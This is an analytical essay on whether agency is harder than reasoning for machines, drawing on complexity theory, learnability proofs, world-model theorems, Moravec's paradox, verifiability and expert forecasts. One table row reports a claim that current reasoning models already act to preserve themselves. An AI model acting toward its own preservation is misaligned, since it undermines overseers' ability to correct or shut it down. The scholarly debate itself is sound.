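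Henrich's hunters suggest a way to reconcile the two orders. Their ancestors found the technique by acting, with great difficulty, and the young then learned it by copying. LLMs have copied on a far larger scale, but from text written by people who could already act, so agency originally came first. LLMs are good evidence that a system can acquire reasoning without going through the history that produced it, but not that reasoning could have arisen in a world without agents. A defender of Chen and colleagues needs only the first claim, while an enactivist who makes a point about origins is addressing the second, so the two are often arguing about different claims.

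Machines had a narrow kind of agency before the present generation of LLMs existed, so the order among machines is not simply the reverse of the order in nature. AlphaGo pursued victory at Go with great success, and other programs learned to play computer games from the screen without knowing the rules in advance. Sutton says in Sequoia Capital's conversation that such successes came where the system knew the consequences of each move, as in board games and formal proofs. He calls learning a model of the world and then planning with it the big ability still missing from the field. Machines were late to gain the kind of agency a squirrel has at a bird feeder, where nobody has written down the rules.

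### Which disagreements are about words

Sutton and Chen could agree on what "intelligent" means without changing what either expects the next model to do. Much the same is true of Floridi and van Lier, and of Barandiaran and Almendros on one side and the functionalists on the other. Keshet's dispute is not merely verbal, because it affects whom we blame when an LLM does harm, but no performance test will settle it. Other disagreements do involve predictions.

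| Question | One expectation | The contrary expectation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where will systems that keep learning in use come from? | Patel: they can start from LLMs | Sutton and Javed: developers must train new networks from scratch |
| Can agents built on LLMs hold on to a goal in unfamiliar conditions? | Gwern: LLMs already have much of what this takes | Constantin in 2023: nobody knows how to build this |
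| Do models act to preserve themselves? | Sekatskaya: current reasoning models already do, in a functional sense | Constantin: not robustly, without something further that current models lack |
| Will one AI agent dominate? | Barak: less likely, if agents share their predictors | Likelier, if the agentic part proves decisive and hard to copy |

The second question bears most directly on whether agency is hard for machines. Gwern would expect an agent with a decent harness and some training on tasks to keep performing well in unfamiliar situations. Constantin's 2023 argument implies that performance would drop sharply when the agent has to work out what its goal means in a world it can't yet describe.

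## What complexity theory says is hard

The computational meaning of "hard" is the only one of the four that mathematicians can study by proof, before anyone builds a machine or trains a network. Some researchers have used such proofs to argue that machines cannot learn human-like cognition, and others to work out what a competent agent must know. Researchers have also used them to rank familiar tasks by difficulty, and the ranking is very different from the order in which machines mastered those tasks.

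### Problem size and growth

Complexity theorists study how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with its size, n, such as the number of errands on a list. If the steps grow as n², doubling the list quadruples the work, and if they grow as 2ⁿ, adding one item doubles it. For n = 100, a computer doing a billion steps per second would finish n² steps in ten microseconds and 2ⁿ steps in about 40 trillion years. Theorists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

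| Class | Problems that belong to it |
| --- | --- |
| P | Some method solves them in polynomial time |
| NP | Some method checks a proposed solution in polynomial time, as when one adds up a route to see if it is under 50 kilometers |
| PSPACE | Some method solves them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
| EXPTIME | Some method solves them in a number of steps no greater than 2 to the power of a polynomial in n |

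Each class contains the ones above it. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, and most believe that NP is also larger than P, though no one has proved it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and one can efficiently translate every other problem in the class into it. An efficient method for one complete problem would therefore solve every problem in the class efficiently.

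These classes describe the worst case. A solver has to be right on every input, including the hardest one of each size, so a problem can be intractable even if nearly all the instances people meet in practice are easy.

### Chess, planning and hidden information

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein published a proof of the theorem stated in their paper's title, *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n*. The theorem covers boards of every size because complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. It doesn't apply to ordinary chess, which has a fixed board and a finite number of positions, so a table could in principle list the best move for each one. Chess programs beat world champions without such a table or a perfect strategy.

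A huge number of possibilities doesn't make a task hard if there is a shortcut through them. Fraenkel uses the game of nim to refute the common view that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves. In nim, two players take turns removing counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A moderately large game of nim has more possible moves than chess, but a child can learn to play it perfectly by writing the heap sizes in binary and always leaving an even number of 1s in every column. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5 (011, 100 and 101), only the middle column has an odd number of 1s, and taking two counters from the heap of 3 makes that number even.

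Booking the meeting was a small planning problem. Since 1971, researchers have studied such problems in STRIPS, a simple language that describes the world as a list of facts, each true or false. An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can perform it, and postconditions, the facts it makes true or false. For example, a room must be free before someone can book it, and booking it makes it no longer free. Bylander proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (1994) that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete in general.

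Simplifying the actions makes planning only a little easier. Bylander's *Complexity Results for Planning* (1991) showed that the problem remains PSPACE-complete even if every action has only two preconditions, both positive, and two postconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) studies actions with just one precondition and one postcondition. That version is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as anything in NP, and its exact complexity class is unknown.

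Much of the difficulty of planning comes from actions that undo the effects of earlier ones. Thirty true-or-false facts allow about a billion combinations, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. If actions can only make facts true, no action is worth repeating, so a plan never has to be longer than the list of actions and is quick to check. Bylander showed that this version is NP-complete. A lot of everyday planning, such as packing for a trip, is closer to this version because it rarely requires undoing earlier steps.

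In chess and in STRIPS planning, the solver sees everything that matters and knows what each action will do. In 1987, Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis dropped both assumptions. They studied an agent that tries to do as well as possible over a limited number of steps when the results of its actions are partly random. If the agent always sees which state it is in, it can work out the best choices in time polynomial in the number of states. If it sees only part of the state, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The agent then has to act on its whole history of observations, and with two possible observations at each step, there are over a million histories after twenty steps. They also showed that even an agent with unlimited time to prepare probably couldn't act optimally with only a modest amount of computing as it went along.

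These limits apply to any solver, whatever it is made of. A squirrel whose rivals may have found some of its buried nuts has a problem with hidden information, and so does a person deciding whether to wait for Ben's reply. If brains have the same basic limits as computers, neither can find the best course of action in general, so they rely on habits and good guesses. These work because most situations that animals and people meet are far from the worst case, and evolution had a very long time to fit the habits to them.

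Worst-case complexity is therefore a poor argument that agency is hard for machines. It applies to squirrels and computers alike, so it can't explain why squirrels are better at acting in the world. The argument also works only if planning and acting are harder than what machines did first, such as playing chess. But generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE, including propositional planning.

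### Long answers and hard choices

In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of n discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. The player moves one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. To free the largest disc, the player must first move the n − 1 discs above it to the spare peg, then move the largest, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If T(n) is the number of moves, this gives

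T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1

so 10 discs need 1,023 moves and 20 need 1,048,575.

Yet the player can easily choose each move without looking ahead. On odd-numbered moves, the player moves the smallest disc one peg along, always in the same direction around the three pegs. On even-numbered moves, the player makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disc where it is. Fraenkel makes the same distinction for games, where a strategy can be good even if play lasts exponentially long.

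A problem can be hard even when its answer is short. If a table has room for every block, anyone can rearrange n toy blocks into any set of stacks in at most 2n moves, by first putting every block on the table and then building the stacks. But finding the shortest sequence of moves is NP-hard.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a paper by researchers at Apple, compared reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, with standard models from the same developers, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3. The researchers tested them on puzzles that can be made larger by adding discs, checkers, blocks or passengers waiting to cross a river. On small puzzles the standard models did as well or better, and used less text. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. On large ones the accuracy of both fell to zero, and the paper concluded that both kinds have the same fundamental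 limitations.

That conclusion does not hold for Hanoi, because adding discs makes the answer longer without making each move harder to choose. Suppose a model gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time, with independent errors. It will solve 97 percent of puzzles with 5 discs, 36 percent with 10 and 2 percent with 12, even though its accuracy per move stays the same. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply whose human author credits the LLM Claude Opus with most of the writing, adds that the test failed to separate reasoning from limits on output, and that some of the puzzles had no solution. It recommends accepting answers in other forms. For example, a program of about ten lines can print the whole solution for any number of discs.

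But length can't be the whole explanation. Under the usual rules, swapping ten red checkers with ten blue ones takes 120 moves, and the same model, with 99.9 percent accuracy per move, would succeed in 89 percent of attempts. The Apple researchers reported a collapse on every puzzle, so the models they tested, which are well over a year old, probably also chose bad moves or lost track of the pieces. Losing track is also a weakness in an agent, because its user cares whether the job gets done. The experiment is decent evidence about reliability over many steps, but much weaker evidence about which problems an LLM can reason through.

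### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Theorists have also explained why intermediate steps help. Nearly all LLMs are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. Each layer updates every position in the text at once, using information from other positions. The number of layers is the same however long the prompt is, so one pass through the network does a lot of work in parallel but only a fixed number of steps in sequence.

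Suppose a prompt describes five colored cups in a row, gives a long list of swaps, such as "swap the first and the third", and asks for the final order. A person would keep the current order in mind and update it after each swap. A transformer that answers immediately has to compute the final order within its fixed number of layers. Theorists believe but haven't proved that no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length.

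William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal defined the limit precisely. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarizes their result as showing that a single pass can compute only what can be expressed in first-order logic with majority quantifiers, a formal language for statements such as "most positions to the left of this one hold an opening bracket". The result assumes that the precision of the numbers inside the network grows only logarithmically with the length of the text.

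*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's power grows with the number of intermediate steps it writes before answering, and that with a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. In the cups example, intermediate steps help because the model can write down the new order after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap to the latest order.

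So an LLM that writes out its work can in principle compute whatever an ordinary computer can in polynomial time. Some critics' argument that LLMs cannot plan because they spend a fixed amount of computation on each token applies only to answers given in a single pass. However, the theorem shows only that suitable parameters exist, and training may never find them. Written steps also add no new information, so the meeting agent could not have learned by reasoning alone that another group had the room.

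### A proof that machines cannot learn to be human-like

Whether training can find suitable parameters is a question about learning. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that for human-like cognition it cannot, at least in any realistic amount of time. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect samples of human behavior. Each sample pairs a situation s with something a person might do in it. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, present or future, to look for a program A no larger than some given size. If B is the set of all possible behaviors and B_s is the set that humans might display in situation s, the program must satisfy

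Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

where n is the length of the situation's description. If two out of ten possible behaviors are human-like, chance is 0.2, and the program only has to beat 0.2 by a margin such as 1/n². The method doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success isn't negligible. Van Rooij and colleagues set this low bar on purpose. If Dr. Ingenia's task is intractable, they argue, the real one must be harder still. They call the task AI-by-Learning.

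Their proof uses a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here the solver receives samples that pair a string of n bits with a one-bit answer, along with a promise. Either some short, fast program predicts every answer, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to find out which. Work by Shuichi Hirahara in 2022 implies that this is intractable, given standard assumptions in the field. The proof then goes as follows:

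1. Suppose somebody has a method that solves AI-by-Learning in polynomial time.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and give its samples to the method, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviors.
3. Test the program that the method returns on fresh samples. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.
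5. This procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time, which is impossible, so the method in step 1 cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system engineers build in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that seems human in casual tests but behaves differently from people in exponentially many situations. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because if the pieces were tractable to build and combine, the whole mind would be too.

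*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the error in what amounts to step 2. The method in step 1 only had to learn from human behavior, but step 2 gives it samples that may have nothing to do with humans. The method could fail on those samples without contradiction. The proof does rule out a method that can learn from any samples that a computer can efficiently generate. But then it only establishes that some functions are easy to compute and infeasible to learn, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

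Guerzhoy shows that if the proof were sound, it would also mean that no machine can learn to label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, because "human behavior" can be replaced with "the labels in ImageNet" without changing the mathematics. Yet networks have learned to label those photographs. The same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell dark images from bright ones.

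He compares the mistake to one about satisfiability, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but a fast method solves it when each condition involves only two variables. Someone who calls a particular list intractable has to show that it isn't one of the easy cases. Human behavior has a great deal of structure (people's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example), and van Rooij and colleagues haven't shown that learning remains hard given that structure.

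Repairing the proof would be difficult because it would require a mathematical definition of human behavior and would have to account for how every learning method suits some kinds of data better than others. One could instead look for a part of human behavior that no machine could learn to predict, such as the messages people encrypt with a secret key. Guerzhoy answers that failing to predict those messages would be uninteresting, and that for other calculations, learning may become easier if the data include the person's written steps.

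His objection seems to refute the proof, though he acknowledges that it doesn't show that learning human behavior is tractable. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), he also argues that human beings arose through a physical process, so if producing creatures with human language is intractable, either something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth or P equals NP. This argument is weaker because the theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is about learning from samples of human behavior, and natural selection had no such samples to copy.

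Even a sound proof would not refute Chen and colleagues' claim about LLMs. Dr. Ingenia's program has to do what a person would do, whereas Chen and colleagues credit a system with intelligence for solving a problem, however it does so. The proof also would not support the view that agency is harder for machines than reasoning, because it applies equally to both.

### What a competent agent must know

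Guerzhoy classifies many arguments against LLMs as claims about what they can learn. One is the AI researcher Yann LeCun's argument that human-level language requires a model of the world and that LLMs lack one. A large enough network could represent such a model, so the dispute is about whether a network can learn it from text.

Researchers use the term "world model" for several things, including video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an estimate of the probability that the world moves to a particular new state when the agent takes a particular action in its present state. They proved that any agent competent at a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals must have one.

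In their setting, a goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to carry out a repair step by step or else find an engineer and report the fault. The number of sub-goals in a sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can query the agent with goals and see its choices can recover each probability P with an error of at most

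√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For an event with probability 0.5 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 at depth 101 and 0.0075 at depth 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it is competent at deep enough goals.

In the proof, the agent faces something like a series of bets. Imagine a robot that sometimes drops the cups it picks up. An experimenter tells it to make 100 attempts and gives it an either-or goal, to succeed at most k times or to succeed more than k times. Its first action commits it to one of the two. A competent agent chooses the likelier one. If its choice changes when k reaches about 70, its grip must work about 70 percent of the time. The robot doesn't have to report this number, and its designers needn't have built a component to store it.

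The result depends on the goals having many steps. Richens and colleagues also considered agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of the next action. They proved that the choices of such an agent, even an optimal one, reveal nothing about the probabilities, so it doesn't need a world model. Brooks held that the world is its own best model and that robots could do without an internal one, which could still be true of agents like these. But his approach can't produce an agent that is good at many different goals with many steps.

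The theorem's conclusion also seems to hold when its assumptions are not fully met. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which should make the guarantee worthless. Their method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents mastered deeper goals.

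Other assumptions are harder to meet outside a laboratory. The result assumes that the agent sees the entire state of the world, that the world's rules never change, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The last assumption fails in an office if a deleted file can't be recovered. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose partly at random, although the random ones yield a less accurate model.

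The theorem supports a modest version of the difficulty claim. Richens and colleagues point out that training an agent to handle a wide range of tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world in which it acts. The theorem also makes it hard for critics of LLMs to maintain that a language-model agent has no model of a setting if it does well at varied, multi-step goals there.

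A system can have an accurate model of its environment and still act badly. Richens and colleagues mention agents that know how their environment works but make errors in planning. The gap between knowing and planning can be large. Bylander proved that finding out whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, even when the planner starts with a complete and correct description of every action. Someone who learned the rules of chess this morning can predict exactly how any move will change the board, but will still lose to every decent club player. An LLM that has learned from text how calendars work and how colleagues behave may likewise have much of the knowledge an agent needs but little of the skill.

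## Evolution, training data and the record of predictions

Moravec thought that animals see and move much better than machines because they inherit the results of a very long evolutionary search. In a passage from *Mind Children* (1988), quoted in the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he wrote that the sensory and motor parts of the human brain hold a billion years of experience about the world and how to survive in it. He considered reasoning a thin layer on top, perhaps less than 100,000 years old and not all that difficult in itself. Algebra seems harder to people than seeing or walking because they are much worse at it.

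Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, apply the idea to chess. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest player in history, but it is no longer hard to write a program that plays far better. They conclude that Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards, and that human intelligence is specialized for survival rather than general. If so, how hard people find a task depends more on how humans evolved than on the task itself.

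Age alone can't be the whole explanation, though. Basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange data far faster than people do.

### What the genome can hold

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used that counterexample to argue that Moravec's explanation needed more detail. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) starts from the brain's computing power. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing does about as much computation as one multiplication and one addition in an artificial network, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is similar to one H100, a chip that AI companies use. A 30-year-old has lived for roughly a billion seconds, so everything they have learned took between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations.

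At one byte per synapse, the strengths of the brain's 100 trillion connections would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Even at two bits per pair, it would hold only 750 megabytes, over 100,000 times too little. So the genes can't list the connection strengths, but they have room for the brain's architecture, its learning rules and some basic instincts. Evolution was therefore a search for good ways to build and train a network, which every child then goes through, rather than the equivalent of a developer training an LLM.

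Erdil then notes that leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain, and far more data, but remain worse at many tasks. He concludes that the brain must have better learning algorithms for those tasks. Its best algorithms should be for skills that are old enough for natural selection to have improved them and that strongly affected how many offspring an animal left. Sight and movement meet both conditions. General reasoning is valuable but too new. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly. Erdil therefore thinks selection for it was weak until human culture began to develop quickly.

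He infers from this that AI should master a task earlier if evolution has done little to optimize humans for it and if developers can supply much more data than a person encounters in a lifetime. He expected mathematics, the reasoning parts of scientific research, software engineering, novels and music to come relatively early, and the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to come late. His criterion for the late jobs is dexterity rather than working in person, since teachers and pharmacists also work in person but their jobs require little dexterity.

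The conclusion of the genome calculation would hold even if the storage figures were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The estimate of computing power is less secure, because the brain's advantage could come from raw computation if a synapse does much more than one multiplication and one addition. The weakest claim is that more evolutionary time produced better algorithms. Erdil acknowledges that the extra time would have added nothing if evolution reached a near-optimal design early. He doubts that it did because AI still performs poorly on some of these tasks, but that poor performance is what he is trying to explain.

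### Skills in which people barely differ

Nobody can directly measure how much evolution has optimized a skill, so Erdil proposes using how much people vary in it as a proxy. Strong selection removes variation. No one has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbor's, but one mathematician can easily be ten times as productive as another. Skills in which people differ little should therefore be the ones that evolution has optimized most, and the hardest for machines to match. This would also explain why the paradox seems so strange. People judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers exceed everyone else, so they rank chess as harder than language and language as harder than controlling their muscles, which Erdil thinks is the reverse of the true order.

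Erdil quantified the chess case in a recorded conversation with his colleague Matthew Barnett in the spring of 2025. A typical club player has an Elo rating of about 1,200 and a world champion about 2,800, which means that the club player would score about one point in 10,000 games against the champion. Erdil estimates that chess programs needed a roughly 100,000-fold improvement in computing power and software combined to get from the lower rating to the higher. Yet the two players' brains are nearly the same size and use about the same energy. He argues that if evolution had tuned people for chess, such a large gap in ability between people couldn't exist, just as no healthy person needs 100,000 times as much food as another.

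The example doesn't control for practice, whereas Erdil's written version compares people with equal training time. A champion has usually practiced since childhood, while a club player may have learned last year. Practice could also explain why people seem to differ little in walking and talking, since almost everyone spends years learning both. The proxy also fails for very simple tasks such as tic-tac-toe, which nearly every adult can play without losing, and so can a short program. It should be treated as only one signal among many, as Erdil describes it.

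### From muscles to agency

In the same conversation, Erdil and Barnett apply the argument to agency, by which they mean executing plans, adapting them as circumstances change and doing simple tasks with reasonable competence. They think commentators overlook these abilities because almost everybody has them. Few people can prove theorems, so a machine that can is impressive, but the economy pays very little for theorems and a great deal for ordinary competence. If people differ little in that competence, the proxy implies that evolution has optimized it and that it will be hard for machines.

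Their evidence is informal. Barnett tried Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, and found that it went in loops, rereading the same content or failing to find the button for the next page. He thought an LLM would probably give a sensible answer if asked how to reach the next page. Erdil saw the same gap between knowledge and action when Anthropic's Claude played Pokémon.

Erdil also describes two puzzles by Colin Fraser, who publishes examples of LLMs' limitations. In one, an LLM can open any of 16 numbered files, one of which contains a password, and each command costs a dollar. The LLM is told that if a file is empty, all the files with lower numbers are empty too. The password must be in the last file, because if that file were empty, all the others would be too. Even reasoning models opened files at random. In the other puzzle, a password worth three dollars is in one of ten files, and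 each look costs a dollar. The first look finds the password only one time in ten, and searching until it turns up costs $5.50 on average, so the right choice is not to play, but the models usually played.

These puzzles are useful because they are too short for forgetting to explain the failures, and the second tests whether a system can recognize that it shouldn't act at all. But they are anecdotes about models now well over a year old, and the errors may have a simpler cause than a missing faculty. Developers reward models for completing tasks with the tools they have, which could easily teach a model to use them when it shouldn't.

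The evolutionary argument is less convincing for agency than for sight. A worm that follows a chemical gradient is using an old skill that its life depends on. A clerk who files a permit application on time uses some old abilities, such as attention and persistence, but also relies on calendars, forms and promises to strangers, which are all recent. Erdil's own predictions also weaken the argument. In December 2024 he included substantial parts of high-level management among the tasks that AI should take over relatively early, because large-scale management is new and people differ enormously in how well they do it. Yet managers spend much of their time making and adapting long-term plans, which he called hard for AI a few months later.

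The two are compatible if evolution tuned basic competence but not excellence. That leads to the unusual prediction that machines will struggle to become as reliable as an ordinary clerk, but once they do, will advance quickly from clerk to executive.

### The tasks nobody counts

Narayanan doubts that there is anything to explain. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that no one has tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate each by its difficulty for people and for AI, and plot the results. In practice, AI researchers discuss the tasks that interest them and pay little attention to those that are easy for both, such as judging how bright an image is, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or deciphering a lost script. Tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI make good research problems, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for AI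 make good products. If researchers look mainly at these two groups, they will see a negative relationship between difficulty for people and difficulty for AI, whether or not one exists across all tasks.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of the four combinations. An observer who sees all of them finds no correlation. Now suppose another observer remembers all 50 mismatched tasks but only 5 from each matched group.

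| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy for people | 5 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Hard for people | 25 of 25 | 5 of 25 |

For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the correlation is

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

With all 100 tasks, the correlation is (625 − 625) / 2,500 = 0. With the 60 that the second observer remembers, it is (25 − 625) / 900, or about −0.67. The same selection can reverse a real relationship. If people and machines mostly found the same tasks hard, with 35 tasks in each matched group and 15 in each mismatched one, the true correlation would be +0.4. An observer who remembered all the mismatched tasks but only a fifth of the matched ones would calculate −0.36.

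This refutes the popular slogan that whatever is hard for people is easy for AI. It is a weaker objection to Erdil's claim, which is only that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI correlate weakly at best. His theory is about the causes of difficulty, and testing it would require independent measures of a skill's age and its effect on survival.

Narayanan also disputes the evolutionary explanation. Moravec's examples of easy reasoning were programs such as the STRIPS planner, which worked in small worlds with complete rules and broke down outside them. Reasoning about law or medicine requires common sense, which believers in Moravec's paradox usually classify as hard for machines. Narayanan suspects there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could acquire without everything animals learned before it. Erdil assumes such a skill exists when he treats reasoning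 as new.

Narayanan's best evidence is the history of computer vision. Sight is about as old as any skill on Moravec's list, yet object recognition improved sharply around 2012 and 2013, when researchers began running neural networks on graphics chips. Most of the scientific ideas dated from the 1980s, so Moravec could have attributed to evolution a difficulty that came from a lack of hardware.

Erdil can reply that large amounts of data and computation made up for an inferior algorithm, as his theory allows. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because he can explain an old skill's late arrival by its age and an early arrival by data. To test the theory, someone would have to measure both influences before knowing the result.

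### Practice, data and checking

Narayanan suggests instead that reasoning improves fastest where a machine can check it. A chess program can play millions of games and learn who won each one, but no program can write millions of legal arguments and learn immediately which ones were good. Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, made this idea into a rule in July 2025. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

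Wei sets out five conditions: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. A sudoku puzzle is slow to solve but trivial to check. A new diet, such as eating only bison and broccoli, is easy to propose, but it would take years to find out whether it is healthy. Preparation can also make a task easier to check, as when someone writes tests for a program in advance. Wei thinks fast checking is why AI has progressed so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

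Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reached a similar view in *Verifiability*. He predicts what AI will take over by asking whether a system can practice the task. The system must be able to start again and make many attempts efficiently, and it must be possible to reward each attempt automatically. Otherwise, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that abilities learned elsewhere will carry over. He adds that in the 1980s the best predictor of what computers would take over was whether a programmer could write down the steps.

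Wei supports his rule by pointing out that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that AI has solved most of them. This evidence has the same defect that Narayanan found in the paradox. Wei says that hard-to-check benchmarks would struggle to become popular, so the sample contains few tasks on which the rule could fail. Conversation is a better test, and it suggests that verifiability is not a complete explanation. No program can reliably judge whether a condolence letter is any good, but LLMs learned to write them by imitating an enormous number of examples, so for conversation the amount of training data mattered more than verifiability.

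The three explanations agree about many tasks. The informative ones are those where they differ:

| Task | Evolutionary age | Training data | Verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognizing objects in photographs | Late | Early, once people have labeled enough photographs | Early |
| Holding a conversation | Early | Early | Late |
| Writing an original legal argument | Early | Fairly early | Late |
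| Walking in a simulated street | Late | Late | Early |
| Completing forms on a mock website | Late, if agency is an old skill | Late, until someone records people doing it | Early |
| Running an office project for six months | Late, if agency is an old skill | Late | Late |

The row about forms best separates the three explanations for agency. In a copy of a calendar system, an agent can book the same meeting a million times, and a program can check every result. The agent can't replay a real negotiation with Ben, who would remember the earlier attempts. If verifiability explains the difficulty, agents should quickly become good at software and routine computer work, where developers can build practice environments, and lag wherever success takes months to judge. Agency would then not be a single ability that machines have or lack. If evolutionary age explains it, agents should be noticeably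 weak at both kinds of work, because they lack the algorithms for noticing trouble and changing course. If the problem is a lack of data, companies can solve it by paying people to record their work, which should take years rather than decades.

How agents perform outside their practice environments is therefore crucial. If an agent trained on mock websites can handle an unfamiliar one, practice is building a general ability. If it can't, developers will have to build an environment for every job, and for a long time agents will be unable to do the jobs that nobody can simulate.

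Wei's rule about verifiability may also hold for only one period of AI research. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used a similar criterion in 2013 to estimate which jobs computers could take over. They expected computers to do well where people could specify a problem and readily evaluate success, because a programmer would have to write rules for every contingency. Neural networks then learned many tasks from data without anyone writing the rules. Erdil thinks clear specifications still matter, but now because they make reinforcement learning easier. A new training method could make Wei's rule outdated in the same way.

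### What experts expected in 2016

Surveys of AI researchers recorded forecasts that can be checked against later results. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers about 32 tasks, with four assigned to each person at random. For each task, one group of respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance that the task was feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore (2023) compared those estimates with what developers had publicly achieved by February 2023.

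| Task | Median years to an even chance | Achieved by February 2023? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Play new levels of Angry Birds better than the best people | 4 | No |
| Beat top StarCraft II players from video of the screen | 5 | No |
| Answer factual questions better than experts | 5 | Yes |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 5.5 | No |
| Write good Python code for simple algorithms | 10 | Yes |
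| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 10 | Yes |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 | No |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 kilometers with a two-legged robot | 10 | No |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 35 | No |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 50 | No |

Moravec's paradox was almost thirty years old by then, but the researchers expected the opposite order, with machines folding laundry 30 years before they matched the best young mathematicians. Their median forecasts for jobs followed the same pattern, with truck driving automated in 10 years, surgery in 30 and AI research in 50. Erdil instead expects AI research to be among the first tasks automated and surgery among the last.

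Recent results in mathematics support Erdil. Wing VC's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* reports that systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. The Putnam is a different contest, but a forecast of 2051 now looks decades too late. The result supports Wei just as much, however, because machines can check answers in mathematics.

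The forecasts were much better on average than these errors suggest. Levermore judged that AI had achieved 10 of the 32 tasks; the researchers had expected about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The researchers scored 0.21, while answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. Making every forecast 1.5 times later would have worsened the score to about 0.27, and making every forecast 1.5 times earlier would have worsened it to about 0.29. Shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31, so the researchers had some idea of which tasks would come sooner.

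The forecasters were too optimistic about several tasks that require agency and too pessimistic about several that do not. Eight of the tasks had a median forecast of 5.5 years or less, and four of those had not happened: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and laundry. All four require a system to act and respond to the consequences. Six tasks with a median forecast of 10 years had already happened: writing code, transcribing speech, reconstructing a scene from video, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining moves in a game. None of these requires sustained action. Two of them rely on perception, which on Moravec's account should have been as hard as movement. Whether a task arrived early or late therefore depended more on whether it required answering or acting than on whether it was abstract or physical.

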